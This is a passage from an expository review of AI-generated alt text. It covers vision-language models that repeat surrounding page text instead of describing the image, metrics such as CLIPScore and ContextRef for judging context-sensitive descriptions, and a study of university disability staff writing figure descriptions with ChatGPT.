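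For example, a city might tweet "Our new bronze horse is coming to the park" with a photograph of an empty pedestal. The candidate descriptions might be "An empty stone pedestal in a park" and "A new bronze horse in the park". The false description shares five words with the tweet, in the same order, and the true one shares only "park", so the system would choose the false one. Reranking helps when the tweet mentions what is visible, but the system can't detect whether the tweet does so.

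### When the image and the text disagree

Even a model that didn't learn to copy may follow the text when it conflicts with the image. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten vision-language models on 1,000 questions about everyday photographs. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two similar statements, one giving the right answer and the other a wrong answer. The models answered from the image alone, the text alone, and both together. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors.

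The researchers considered only questions for which the image alone and the text alone led to different answers. They calculated

text preference = T / (T + I)

Here T is the number of answers given with both inputs that matched the text-only answer, and I is the number that matched the image-only answer. Answers that matched neither don't count. The results with false text were:

| Model | Accuracy with the image alone (%) | Accuracy with false text added (%) | Text preference (%) |
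|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 81.0 | 37.6 | 74.4 |
| Phi-3.5 | 75.7 | 35.2 | 74.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0 | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 |

Claude Sonnet was about as accurate with false text as without it, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points. Qwen2-VL-7B had a fairly low preference for text, but its accuracy still fell by about 35 points because many of its answers matched neither the image nor the text. Misleading text can therefore make a description worse even if the model doesn't repeat it.

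Another task in the study is closer to describing an image on a web page. The models had to name a website's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML. The researchers had inserted a false brand name into the HTML, as a phishing site might. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 41.4%, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet followed the false name in less than 1% of the relevant cases. Screenshots often include a readable logo, which may make this conflict easier to resolve than one about a small detail in a photograph.

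Deng and colleagues also found that irrelevant passages had more influence when they seemed relevant to the question. This is a problem for alt text because the text around an image is usually on the same topic. Phi-3.5 also followed the text more often when it came before the image.

The researchers suggest that the cause may be the large share of plain text in the models' training. If a model trains on N text-only examples and M examples that include images, their upper bounds on its expected error contain these terms:

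- for tasks with images: N / (N + M) × ε
- for text-only tasks: M / (N + M) × ε

The quantity ε is the error from learning both kinds of task together. With nine text-only examples for every example with an image, the weights on ε are 0.9 and 0.1, so the bound is looser for images. But an upper bound doesn't show the actual size of the error, and a model that is worse with images won't necessarily follow false text. The theory is plausible, but the experiments don't confirm it.

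Not all models prefer text to images. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, gave four open models mismatched pairs, such as a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked them to report what one or the other showed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favored the image and had much more trouble reporting the caption. LLaVA-1.5 tended to follow the caption on two of the five datasets, and Qwen2.5-VL did so on two others.

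Hua and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. On one dataset, the classifiers could recover the content of both the image and the caption, and those trained on the final layers could also predict almost perfectly whether the two agreed. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect a conflict, even when the model answered from the wrong source.

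Persuasive wording can give text more influence over a model's answers about an image. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, selected 920 multiple-choice questions about images that all 11 of their models answered correctly, then sent each model a message promoting a wrong answer through repetition, argument, claimed expertise or emotional appeal. After one message, average accuracy fell to 16.3% for GPT-4o mini, 27.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 69.9% for GPT-4o and 84.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Product pages use similar persuasive techniques. But these figures may overstate the risk for alt text, because a user's message in a chat may influence a model more than text on a page, and the researchers had switched off the models' thinking modes.

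Tests on newer models suggest that the balance between image and text depends on the task. *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026) made either the image or the text harder to read and measured how far each model shifted toward the other source. With arithmetic problems, five of six open models shifted more when the text was harder to read. With 229 charts paired with contradictory reports, all six open models shifted more when the chart was harder to read, as did GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

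*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) reports a similar dependence within a single small model, Qwen3.5-4B. With clear inputs, the model favored the image for questions about documents but the text for questions about real-world scenes. With mild blur, it favored the text for documents too. If the same holds for image descriptions, small thumbnails and heavily compressed photographs are especially likely to get descriptions that repeat the page.

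All these experiments tested models on answering questions, and none included the leading models of late 2026. Their false texts also contradicted the image on the exact point in question, which ordinary pages rarely do. However, a model writing a description can choose what to mention, so it has more opportunities to add something from the page. The rates are evidence that the problem exists and varies widely by model, but they don't predict how often a current model's alt text will repeat the page.

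### Repetition that sounds like confirmation

The most common harm is probably wasted time, because the listener hears the page's content again and still doesn't know what the picture looks like. Someone who has read that a sculpture celebrates the city's founders learns nothing new from the description "a sculpture celebrating the city's founders", which leaves out whether the sculpture is a figure on a horse or a steel arch.

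Alt text that repeats the page can also hide evidence that the page is wrong. Suppose a news site captions a photograph "Rioters in the main square", but the picture shows people standing quietly with candles. Sighted readers can see the candles and doubt the caption. If the alt text is "A crowd of rioters in a city square", blind readers can't make that check, and the photograph seems to support the caption.

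Listeners may reasonably treat a description as a second source, but an echo is only the first source again. Suppose someone reading the rental listing is 70% sure that the property has a basketball hoop. A description made from the photograph alone would mention a hoop with probability 0.9 if there is one and 0.1 if there isn't. If the description mentions it, Bayes' rule gives

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.95

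If the model always repeats the listing, both probabilities are 1, and the listener should remain 70% sure. If it repeats the listing half the time and otherwise relies on the photograph, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.55, and the listener should be about 80% sure. The listener hears the same words in all three cases and usually can't know how often the model copies. A listener who assumes the description is independent of the listing will be too confident.

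The extension study shows that agreement with the page can increase trust. Participants rated context-aware descriptions 3.75 for plausibility on average, compared with 3.27 for context-free ones. One participant trusted the context-aware description more because it repeated some of the details on the web page. But in the technical test, both kinds of description had similar shares of accurate sentences, so the extra trust seems larger than any difference in accuracy the researchers could detect.

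That trust may have been reasonable. The names in these descriptions were correct, and a description that matches the page is less likely to be about the wrong image. But Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel warn that context-aware descriptions could be riskier even if they contain fewer errors, because errors that come from the page are easier to believe. They add that their participants may know more than others about false details in AI output because they are experienced users of AI description tools.

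More detail didn't always make participants trust a description more. The participant who valued the match with the page also said of a product description, "the more details it gets into, the less trust I have". He suspected that the model was inventing them. Another participant had similar doubts about surprisingly detailed product descriptions. This suspicion could protect listeners from invented details, but it may not help against descriptions that repeat the page if listeners use the page to decide which details to believe.

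### Changing one input at a time

When the page and the image agree, a description that repeats the page can be identical to a good description of the image. If an article is about a bronze sculpture and the photograph shows one, "a bronze sculpture" could have come from the article or the photograph. A tester can find out which by changing one and keeping the other the same.

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
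|---|---|---|
| Different image, same page | The description hardly changes | The content comes from the page |
| Different image, same page | The description fits the new image | The content comes from the image, but the page may or may not influence the emphasis |
| Same image, different page | The description hardly changes | The model makes little use of the page |
| Same image, different page | The emphasis changes and every detail is still visible | The page guides the choice of details |
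| Same image, different page | Details appear that the image doesn't show | The model is echoing |

A test needs to vary both the image and the page. A model that never receives the page would pass any test that changes only the image, and a model that copies the page would seem very responsive to context if only the page changed. Developers want a description that takes its facts from the image and uses the page to decide which ones to emphasize.

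Small changes to the photograph give clearer results than large ones. If a tester replaces the park photograph with one of a parking lot, the mismatch with the sculpture article may be so obvious that the model ignores the article. If the tester edits out only the sculpture, as Wen and colleagues did with objects in their scenes, the park still fits the article. A model that still describes a bronze figure is then relying on the article or on what usually stands on pedestals. Giving the model the edited photograph without the article would help to show which.

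A tester also has to read the outputs, not just search them for the word "sculpture", because a correct description can contain the word, as in "An empty pedestal with no sculpture on it". Models can also produce different descriptions from the same inputs, so the tester should run the unchanged version several times to see how much the descriptions normally vary.

Deng and colleagues included true, false and irrelevant text because a model that ignored all text would get a perfect score on a test containing only false text. When writing alt text, such a model would do no better than one given no context.

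Ghosh and colleagues use a measure that can detect a shift before the answer changes:

m = (1/|a_T|) log p(a_T | c) − (1/|a_I|) log p(a_I | c)

Here a_T is the answer the text supports, a_I is the answer the image supports, |a_T| and |a_I| are their lengths in tokens, and c is the prompt with both inputs. Each half of the formula is one answer's average log probability per token. A positive m favors the text, and a negative m favors the image. In the arithmetic tests, the sign of m matched the model's choice in 75.4% of the cases where that choice was clear.

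A developer could use the same formula to compare "a bronze figure on a pedestal" with "an empty pedestal" while blurring the photograph in steps. The measure requires the probabilities of specific texts, which many commercial models don't provide. It also compares only two texts the tester wrote, so it would miss an unexpected echo such as the social media page behind the woman on the ledge.

### Ways to prevent echoing

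The simplest defense is to instruct the model to focus on the image, but this has a limited effect. In Deng and colleagues' study, the instruction raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy from 28.7% to 34.3% when the text was false, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 50.8% to 54.8%. Newer models may follow such an instruction better.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's extension instead filters the page, keeping only words that GPT-4V can match to something visible. This should remove summaries and most statements about the page's purpose. The false basketball hoop is a harder case, because GPT-4V has to judge whether the word matches the photograph while the word is in its input.

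*SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) suggests how difficult that judgment is. It tested models on photographs with inserted text that conflicted with the scene. When asked whether the two were consistent, GPT-4o mini identified only 13.9% of the conflicts and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 35.2%. When asked for the country, they followed the inserted text in 56.8% and 37.7% of cases, respectively. Text inside a photograph is different from text on a page, and current models may do better, but a filter that missed most conflicts would offer little protection.

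The extension study doesn't show how well its filter worked, because descriptions made with the page's full HTML did about as well in the technical test. GPT-4V may have produced summaries only occasionally in early trials, or the prompt for the final test may have prevented them.

If the model describes the image before reading the page, the system has a record of what it reported without the page's influence, and a later step can add names and reorder the details. But the first description may omit what the page is about. If it mentions only the gazebo, the later step needs to return to the photograph for the missing detail. Asking "What is on the pedestal?" reveals less of the article than "Describe the bronze horse on the pedestal." Even a neutral question can lead to an invented answer, as when Nie and colleagues' program described the black crow's belly as white.

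Training on mismatched pairs had the largest measured effect. Deng and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 examples, divided equally among text-only tasks, ordinary questions about images, and questions with true, false and irrelevant text. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 50.8% to 82.7%. With true text, both models' accuracy fell by about five points, presumably because they relied on the text less.

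The benefit varied across other tasks. On the brand test, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's average accuracy across the three kinds of text rose from 46.4% to 72.3%, but on mathematical problems it rose by less than one point. A developer who wants better alt text should therefore train on real pages and images. The pages should include accurate ones, because a model trained only on misleading pages could learn to ignore context.

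A mismatched example discourages echoing only if its target description matches what the image shows. Droutsas and colleagues' random prompts created many mismatches, but the players were supposed to write alt text that suited those prompts.

Hua and colleagues intervened more directly, on a component of Qwen2.5-VL called an attention head, which helped the model report whichever source the prompt asked about. Multiplying the head's output by ten improved accuracy on nearly all the datasets they checked. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on short answers about an image or a caption, not on descriptions that need to use both.

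Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel suggest running a model several times and comparing the results to expose errors. This can reveal details that the model invents at random, but it is less suited to catching details echoed from the page. Every run receives the same page, so the same false hoop could appear each time, and the agreement would make it more convincing.

Offering a context-free description alongside the context-aware one avoids this problem, because the page can't influence the context-free version. If only the context-aware description of the rental property mentions a hoop, the listener has a reason to ask the host about it. The hoop might still be real, since a short context-free description leaves out many things. Listeners would also have to hear and compare two descriptions for every image, and participants in the extension study rarely opened even the longer version of a single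 description. Software could compare the descriptions for them and add a warning only when a difference matters, such as "The listing mentions a basketball hoop, but a description made without the listing did not."

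## Measuring whether a description fits its context

Swapping images and pages can show where a description's content comes from, but someone still has to read the results. Developers who compare models on thousands of images want a score that a program can calculate. A badly designed score can mislead them. For example, a description that repeated its prompt got full marks on Droutsas and colleagues' count of context details. Most older scores are also inadequate because they don't take the page into account.

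### Comparing descriptions with human-written ones

Reference-based scores such as BLEU and CIDEr measure how closely a description resembles one or more reference descriptions that people wrote for the same image. The calculation doesn't use the page, but Kreiss and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that such scores could capture context if people wrote the references with the page in front of them. The gazebo description would then score poorly against a reference from the article on sculpture, such as "A bronze figure on a pedestal".

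This requires new references for every page that uses an image, preferably several for each, because people word things differently. In an example from *Early Accessibility*, the human-written labels for one button were "delete", "delete button" and "its a standard button for deleting text". If the third were the only reference, a program that wrote "delete" would score zero on exact word matches, even though its label is good.

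Most images that need alt text have no reference description. Kapur and Kreiss (2024) raised a further objection, concluding that reference-based scores are biased against the preferences of blind and low-vision users. *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility of Lightweight VLMs and Custom LLM-Evals* (2025) cites this objection as a reason for using other measures.

### CLIPScore

A referenceless metric scores a description without comparing it to one written by a person. The best known is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers of the same length. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

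Each embedding can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

cos(i, d) = (i · d) / (|i| |d|)

Here i is the image's embedding and d is the description's. The dot product, i · d, comes from multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |i| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. CLIPScore replaces any negative value with zero:

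CLIPScore = max(cos(i, d), 0)

The page doesn't appear in this formula, so the gazebo description gets the same score in the article on gazebos as in the article on sculpture. A better version of CLIP would change the score by the same amount on both pages.

CLIPScore is good at detecting descriptions that belong to another picture. When Kreiss and colleagues randomly reassigned the descriptions from their Wikipedia experiment to different images, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43. (The usual software multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so 0.73 probably corresponds to a cosine of about 0.29. Even a well-matched image and text are far from pointing the same way.)

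It is much worse at predicting which descriptions readers prefer. For the 68 descriptions that blind and low-vision participants rated inside Wikipedia articles, its correlation with their overall ratings was 0.075. None of its correlations with either group's ratings was statistically significant.

The researchers also tested SPURTS, a metric that scores a description's wording without using the image. SPURTS correlated with the overall ratings of blind and low-vision participants, but mainly because both rose with length. Length alone explained 15.2% of the variation in ratings, and adding SPURTS raised that only to 16.6%. SPURTS also tended to give higher scores to descriptions that these participants thought contained too much irrelevant information. Because SPURTS ignores the image, a developer who relied on it would reward long descriptions even when they were false.

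### Adding the article to the formula

As a first attempt at a context-sensitive metric, Kreiss and colleagues added the article's embedding, c, to the calculation:

score = d̂ · c + d · (î − ĉ)

A hat means that the arrow has been rescaled to length 1. The first part rewards a description for resembling the article. The second rewards it for covering what the image adds to the article. With the same CLIP embeddings, the correlations with people's ratings changed as follows:

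| Raters and question | CLIPScore | With the article |
|---|---|---|
| Blind and low-vision, overall | 0.075 | 0.201 |
| Blind and low-vision, imaginability | 0.104 | 0.182 |
| Blind and low-vision, relevance | 0.086 | 0.202 |
| Blind and low-vision, irrelevance | 0.090 | 0.142 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image, overall | −0.013 | 0.238 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image, imaginability | 0.064 | 0.315 |
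| Sighted, after seeing the image, overall | 0.139 | 0.331 |
| Sighted, after seeing the image, relevance | 0.106 | 0.240 |

Every correlation rose, which Kreiss and colleagues call encouraging for a simple proof of concept. But the new score explains only about 4% of the variation (a correlation of 0.201, squared) in blind and low-vision participants' overall ratings, compared with 11% for sighted people who had seen the image. With 68 descriptions, the 95% confidence interval around 0.201 runs from about −0.04 to 0.42, so the true correlation could be zero. A study would need nearly 200 descriptions to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small.

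The pattern of gains is also odd, because the relevance correlations should have risen most if the article mainly helped the metric measure relevance. Instead, the two largest gains, which were tied, were both for sighted people who had not yet seen the image. One was for their overall ratings, and the other was for how well they could imagine the image, a question that doesn't concern the article.

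The formula itself has a problem. If d, c and i all have length 1, the hats make no difference, and the article drops out:

d · c + d · (i − c) = d · i

This leaves plain CLIPScore, apart from its cutoff at zero. One way to keep the article in the score is to rescale the difference, i − c, to length 1 as well. The accessible web version of the paper by Kreiss and colleagues gives the formula in words. That formula rescales the image and the article separately, but not their difference.

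The printed formula leaves d and c at their original lengths in places, so the article might still have had some influence. Multiplying it out gives

|d| (d̂ · î) + (|c| − |d|) (d̂ · ĉ)

The article then affects the score only to the extent that its arrow and the description's differ in length, and resembling the article lowers the score if the description's arrow is longer, which would be a strange way to measure relevance. The correlations did change, so the researchers' software can't have used the version that cancels, but the formula alone doesn't show whether the software used the original lengths or an extra rescaling.

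To see what the extra rescaling does, suppose the article's arrow is (1, 0) and the image's is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Subtracting the article's arrow from the image's gives (−0.4, 0.8), which has length 0.894 and becomes (−0.447, 0.894) after rescaling. A description that copies the page, also (1, 0), scores 1 − 0.447, or about 0.55, while one that matches the image exactly scores 0.6 + 0.447, or about 1.05.

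| Description | Difference not rescaled | Difference rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the page | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Matches the image | 1.00 | 1.05 |

In this example, rescaling widens the gap between a good description and an echo. But real images and texts have much lower cosines than 0.6, and this changes the result. If L is the length of i − c, the rescaled score equals

(1/L) (d · i) + (1 − 1/L) (d · c)

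When the cosine between article and image is above 0.5, L is less than 1 and resemblance to the article slightly lowers the score, while below 0.5 resemblance raises it. In an invented but more typical case, the cosine between article and image is 0.2, and a true description has a cosine of 0.3 with the image and 0.6 with the article. The description scores about 0.363, and a copy of the article scores slightly higher, at about 0.368.

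CLIP reads at most 77 tokens of text, so it leaves out most of an article. It also crops images to their central region, so a sculpture near the edge of the park photograph might not affect the score.

*Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) used Concadia to train CLIP to score descriptions above captions, without giving it the articles the images came from. This improved CLIP's agreement with people's ratings of descriptions. Agreement on irrelevant details did not significantly improve, which the paper attributes to the missing context.

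### Ten ways to make a description worse

A metric can correlate with people's ratings for the wrong reasons, as SPURTS did by favoring length. *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines human ratings with tests of how metrics respond to deliberately damaged inputs. It uses 204 images from English Wikipedia, each with its alt text, caption and parts of the article. After the researchers excluded 190 of 358 participants for failing an attention check, they had 768 sets of ratings from sighted people recruited online.

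In these ratings, people considered alt text less useful when it was identical to the caption, which supports the advice against repetition. Longer alt text also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.27, whereas in the 2022 experiment only blind and low-vision participants had preferred it. *ContextRef* suggests that its larger number of ratings made the effect easier to detect, so sighted and blind readers may differ less on length than the earlier result implied.

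Most of the metrics had a correlation of about 0.4 with overall ratings from people who had seen the image. They did less well on the ten tests, each of which changes the description, the image or the article in a way that should lower the score. For example, one test takes a photograph of a man in a T-shirt from the technology conference Gnomedex and replaces the conference's article with the one on Apollo 15.

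The researchers then tuned two metrics on 80% of the data, using both the ratings and the damaged examples, and tested them on the rest. One was the version of CLIPScore that includes the article. The other, called Frozen, gives GPT-2 a representation of the image and measures the probability GPT-2 assigns to the text. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each metric correctly lowered its score.

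| Damage | CLIP before tuning | CLIP after | Frozen before tuning | Frozen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Article from another image | 43.9 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Words in random order | 67.6 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Names and dates replaced | 76.2 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Colors, clothing or ages changed | 89.3 | 89.3 | 71.4 | 75.0 |
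| Object pasted into the image | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| Second half rewritten by GPT-2 | 78.1 | 90.2 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Sentence by GPT-2 added | 65.9 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80.5 | 100.0 | 2.4 | 19.5 |
| Description repeated | 65.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After tuning, CLIP got a perfect score on half of the tests but still did no better than chance when the article was wrong. The gains on that test were also tiny. Out of about 41 descriptions (a fifth of 204), CLIP went from 18 correct to 20 and Frozen from 24 to 27. Random guessing would get at least 27 right about 3% of the time.

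A random article should be an easy case, because telling Gnomedex from Apollo 15 takes only a rough sense of the topic. The gazebo description is a harder case, because it is wrong for the article on sculpture even though the photograph suits both articles. If a metric fails the easy case, there is little reason to trust it with the harder one.

Tuning also lowered CLIP's correlation with people's overall ratings from 0.36 to 0.30, and to 0.27 when the researchers trained it only on the damaged examples. Kreiss and colleagues conclude that handling context may require more fundamental changes than tuning.

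### Why repetition raised the score

Frozen never penalized a description for being repeated, even after training on such cases. The reason lies in how it calculates its score. In *ContextRef*, Kreiss and colleagues gave the language model a text made up of the article's content, the words "High quality, accessible, image description:" and the description itself. The score is the average log probability of the n tokens in this text:

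ℓ = (1/n) Σ log p(xₖ | image, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁), summed over all tokens xₖ

Log probabilities are negative, and those closer to zero belong to tokens that are easier to predict. Once a description has appeared, a second copy is very easy to predict. Suppose a description has ten tokens with an average log probability of −3, and those in the second copy average −0.1. Leaving the article aside, the average rises from −3 to

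(−30 − 1) / 20 = −1.55

An irrelevant sentence can have the same effect. One used in the test was "The elephant is the largest existing land animal." It is ordinary English, and each word makes the next easier to guess. If its ten or so tokens average −2, adding them raises the score from −3 to −2.5. A good description may score lower because names and unusual visual details are hard to predict.

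Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them would penalize repetition, but also every useful extra word. Subtracting the log probability that each token would have without the image might work better. A repeated word is about equally predictable with or without the image, so it would add almost nothing to the total while increasing the number of tokens it is divided by.

The average also includes the article's own tokens, so when the researchers substituted another article, the score could rise only because the new article was easier to predict. This probably added noise to the test of wrong articles.

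### Judges that receive the page

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models as judges. The model receives the description, the image and written criteria, and returns a rating or verdict. It can also receive an entire article, and the criteria can state the image's purpose. This avoids CLIP's 77-token limit and allows the same description to get different ratings on different pages.

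Kumar, Padath and Wang (2025), in *Benchmarking PDF Accessibility Evaluation*, edited research papers to meet or break accessibility rules, then tested five models on them. One of the seven criteria, alt text quality, included whether the text suited its context and whether decorative images were handled properly. For each criterion, a model chose one of four answers: passed, failed, not present or cannot tell. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with expert labels most often, with an accuracy of 0.85 across all seven criteria.

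The models could recognize that alt text such as "Figure" was useless, which a checker that only looks for the alt attribute would miss. But they had trouble with "not present" and "cannot tell", especially for alt text. This matters for judging context because it's often unclear from a page why an image is there, and a model that doesn't answer "cannot tell" will assume a purpose and grade the description against it.

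A newer system lets the judge gather its own evidence. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, assigned a separate AI agent to each of 40 accessibility requirements. The agents could inspect saved copies of web pages, take screenshots and operate controls. On 24 pages from scholarly websites, they were compared with a rule-based checker and a model that received each page's screenshot and accessibility tree:

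| Method | Share of reported problems found (recall) | Share of its findings that were in the reports (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 86% | 56% |
| Model with screenshot and accessibility tree | 67% | 61% |
| Rule-based checker (axe-core) | 36% | 90% |

The agents found 67 of the 78 problems that professional auditors had reported. Nearly half of the agents' findings were not in the reports, though some may have been real problems, because auditors don't necessarily list every fault on every page. The figures cover all types of requirements, including keyboard use, so they don't show how well the agents judge alt text. Each verdict also applies to a whole page, so it doesn't establish that an agent identified the right image.

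Other judges divide quality into several ratings. *Towards Blind and Low-Vision Accessibility* rates each description from 1 to 10 for four situations: finding one's way around a space, social interaction, actions and events, and atmosphere. These ratings don't depend on a particular page, but a developer could weight them differently for a travel site and a news site. Weighting the ratings would be too coarse for the two articles that use the park photograph, since both would probably get the same weights.

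*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* scores audio description for videos, and some of its measures would suit alt text. One penalizes segments that repeat what the listener can already hear. A judge rates each segment's overlap as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is one minus the average. For alt text, the same measure could compare each detail with the article and caption, so that descriptions that repeat them would score lower.

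Another of its measures checks whether the description covers important events. Gemini 2.5 Flash lists those events and, by default, also judges the description against the list, so other models' descriptions are held to one model's selection of what matters. The measure also doesn't penalize omissions, so a description of a single important event could get full marks. Alt text judged this way could score well for being relevant even if it left out the main point.

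The text that misled the model writing the description can also mislead a judge. If the article mentions a new bronze horse and the photograph shows an empty pedestal, a judge given both may accept "a bronze horse". Using two judges would be safer, with one checking each detail against the image alone and the other using the page to decide whether the details matter.

Developers can test whether a judge really uses the page by taking one image, two pages and a description written for each. If S(a, A) is the score of description a on page A, the test is

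[S(a, A) − S(b, A)] − [S(a, B) − S(b, B)]

Suppose a is the gazebo description and A is the article on gazebos, while b and B are the description and article for sculpture. The result should be positive, because each description should score relatively better on its own page. A description that is better written overall gains equally on both pages, so its advantage cancels out. For plain CLIPScore, the result is always zero.

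### Scoring by questions

Another approach checks what a reader could learn from the description. QACE, an early referenceless metric, generated questions from the description and compared the answers found in the description with those found in the image. Kreiss and colleagues noted in 2022 that this tests whether the details are true but not whether they were the right ones to mention. The questions generated from the gazebo description would be about the gazebo, and the description would contain the correct answer to each.

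The questions therefore need to come from somewhere else. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues used questions that blind and low-vision people had asked. Three researchers first judged 30 of the 92 cases independently to agree on how to apply the criteria, and two of them judged the rest. When no description answered the question, the researchers judged the descriptions on other qualities, such as warning that a photograph was blurry or avoiding confident mistakes. This method comes close to measuring usefulness, but it works only where someone has recorded such questions, and few websites record them.

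For a web page, people familiar with its readers could write the questions instead. The score should then measure what the description adds to the page:

gain = Σ w_q [A_q(page and description) − A_q(page alone)], summed over all questions q

A_q is 1 if a reader could answer question q correctly from the material and 0 otherwise. The weights, w_q, add up to 1 and reflect how many readers are likely to have each question. Suppose the article on sculpture already states that the figure is bronze, and there are four equally weighted questions about its material, pose, size and surroundings. "A bronze sculpture" gains nothing because it only repeats the material. "A bronze figure, about life size, kneeling on a pedestal in a park" gains 0.75, if it is true, because it answers the other three questions.

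Subtracting the page's contribution matters because the page alone may answer some of the questions. In this example, the article already answers the question about material, so even a worthless description would score 0.25 without the subtraction.

If a program answers the questions, the gain measures only whether the description contains the information. Measuring whether screen reader users can understand it requires a separate test with them.

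### Agreement with blind readers

The scores from these newer methods are useful only to the extent that they agree with the judgments of people who depend on the descriptions. Kumar and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues compared their systems with expert labels and audits, which is suitable for testing rule compliance. Those comparisons don't show whether blind readers would prefer the descriptions the judges approved.

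Research on guiding people through a scene comes somewhat closer. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* presents a judge called VL-GUIDE-S, which takes an image, a user's request and a description. Six blind and low-vision people took part in the first round of a pilot study that shaped the criteria. The ratings used to test the judge came from 25 sighted people, and those used for part of its training came from GPT-4o mini. The paper mostly measures the judge's agreement with sighted people who applied criteria derived from blind and low-vision users, though it describes the judge as aligned with those users.

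*Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* makes a more direct comparison, although for video. One judge rated each audio description against a professional script, and another rated it against the video itself. Both rated how descriptive, objective, accurate and clear it was. The paper reports that its reference-free measures correlated significantly with ratings from both sighted people and seven blind and low-vision participants. It also argues that measuring similarity to a single reference penalizes valid alternative descriptions and poorly reflects what listeners understand.

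This favors judging a description against the material it describes, but the evidence is thin. Seven people can't represent the range of preferences found in the earlier interviews, and a listener who can't see the video can judge how believable a description sounds but not whether it is accurate. The same paper cites a study of roughly ten-second clips in which a model judge also agreed with blind and low-vision people's ratings. Neither result shows that a judge could tell which details of a photograph matter in a given article.

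*CANVAS* cites a less encouraging result from An and colleagues, who found only weak agreement for automatic metrics. The results may differ because the studies used different metrics, tasks or participants.

Adding more sighted raters can't close this gap. A judge that exactly reproduced the sighted participants' average overall ratings from the 2022 Wikipedia experiment would still correlate at only about 0.5 with the blind and low-vision participants' averages. Some of the shortfall is noise, because only four blind or low-vision people rated each description. More ratings from blind and low-vision readers would show how much of the shortfall is a real difference in what the two groups want.

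## Who states the purpose: authors, software and readers

The page shows only part of an image's purpose. The title of the article on sculpture, for example, shows which object in the park photograph matters, but not why an editor chose that photograph or what a particular reader wants to learn from it. The editor could explain the choice, software could guess the purpose from the kind of page, or readers could say what they want to know.

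### Describing figures that someone else chose

The person who picks an image knows why they chose it and is the obvious one to write its alt text, but the job often goes to someone else. At universities, disability services staff make course readings accessible, including figures from subjects they have never studied. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, Raees, Iwamoto and colleagues (2026) tested whether generative AI helps with this work.

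Twelve staff members wrote alt text for figures from research papers on human-computer interaction. They described four figures from one paper without AI, then four from another with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Without AI, they all used the full 50 minutes and two didn't finish, but with ChatGPT everyone finished within 20 minutes.

For 12 of the figures, the researchers picked the most consistent text of each kind. Eleven HCI specialists then rated the texts for six figures each. The average ratings, out of five, were:

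| Quality | Staff alone | Staff with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.73 | 4.27 |
| Completeness | 3.80 | 4.41 |
| Clarity | 3.60 | 4.24 |
| Effectiveness | 3.17 | 4.15 |
| Descriptiveness | 3.16 | 4.15 |

The advantage was clear for complex figures but disappeared for moderately complex ones, where the texts that staff wrote alone scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.43 against 4.27). Everyone worked without AI first, so practice may explain part of the overall difference.

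The staff added fairly little to what ChatGPT wrote. Most uploaded the whole paper and explained that the text was for students with impaired vision. After that, about 65% of their requests asked for alt text, about 27% asked ChatGPT to analyze the paper or a figure, and fewer than 10% asked it to improve a text. When they edited the text themselves, they mostly changed its form, for example by turning lists into paragraphs. One participant liked the descriptions and "did not feel like adding my own stuff".

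Some errors therefore remained. One figure showed three classroom layouts, with yellow dots marking small devices called ClassBeacons. A rater complained that the description put every device in the right-hand layout at the center of its group, although some were at the ends. The rater also said it didn't mention that a group could have several devices. Someone who knew nothing about HCI could have corrected both errors by looking at the diagram.

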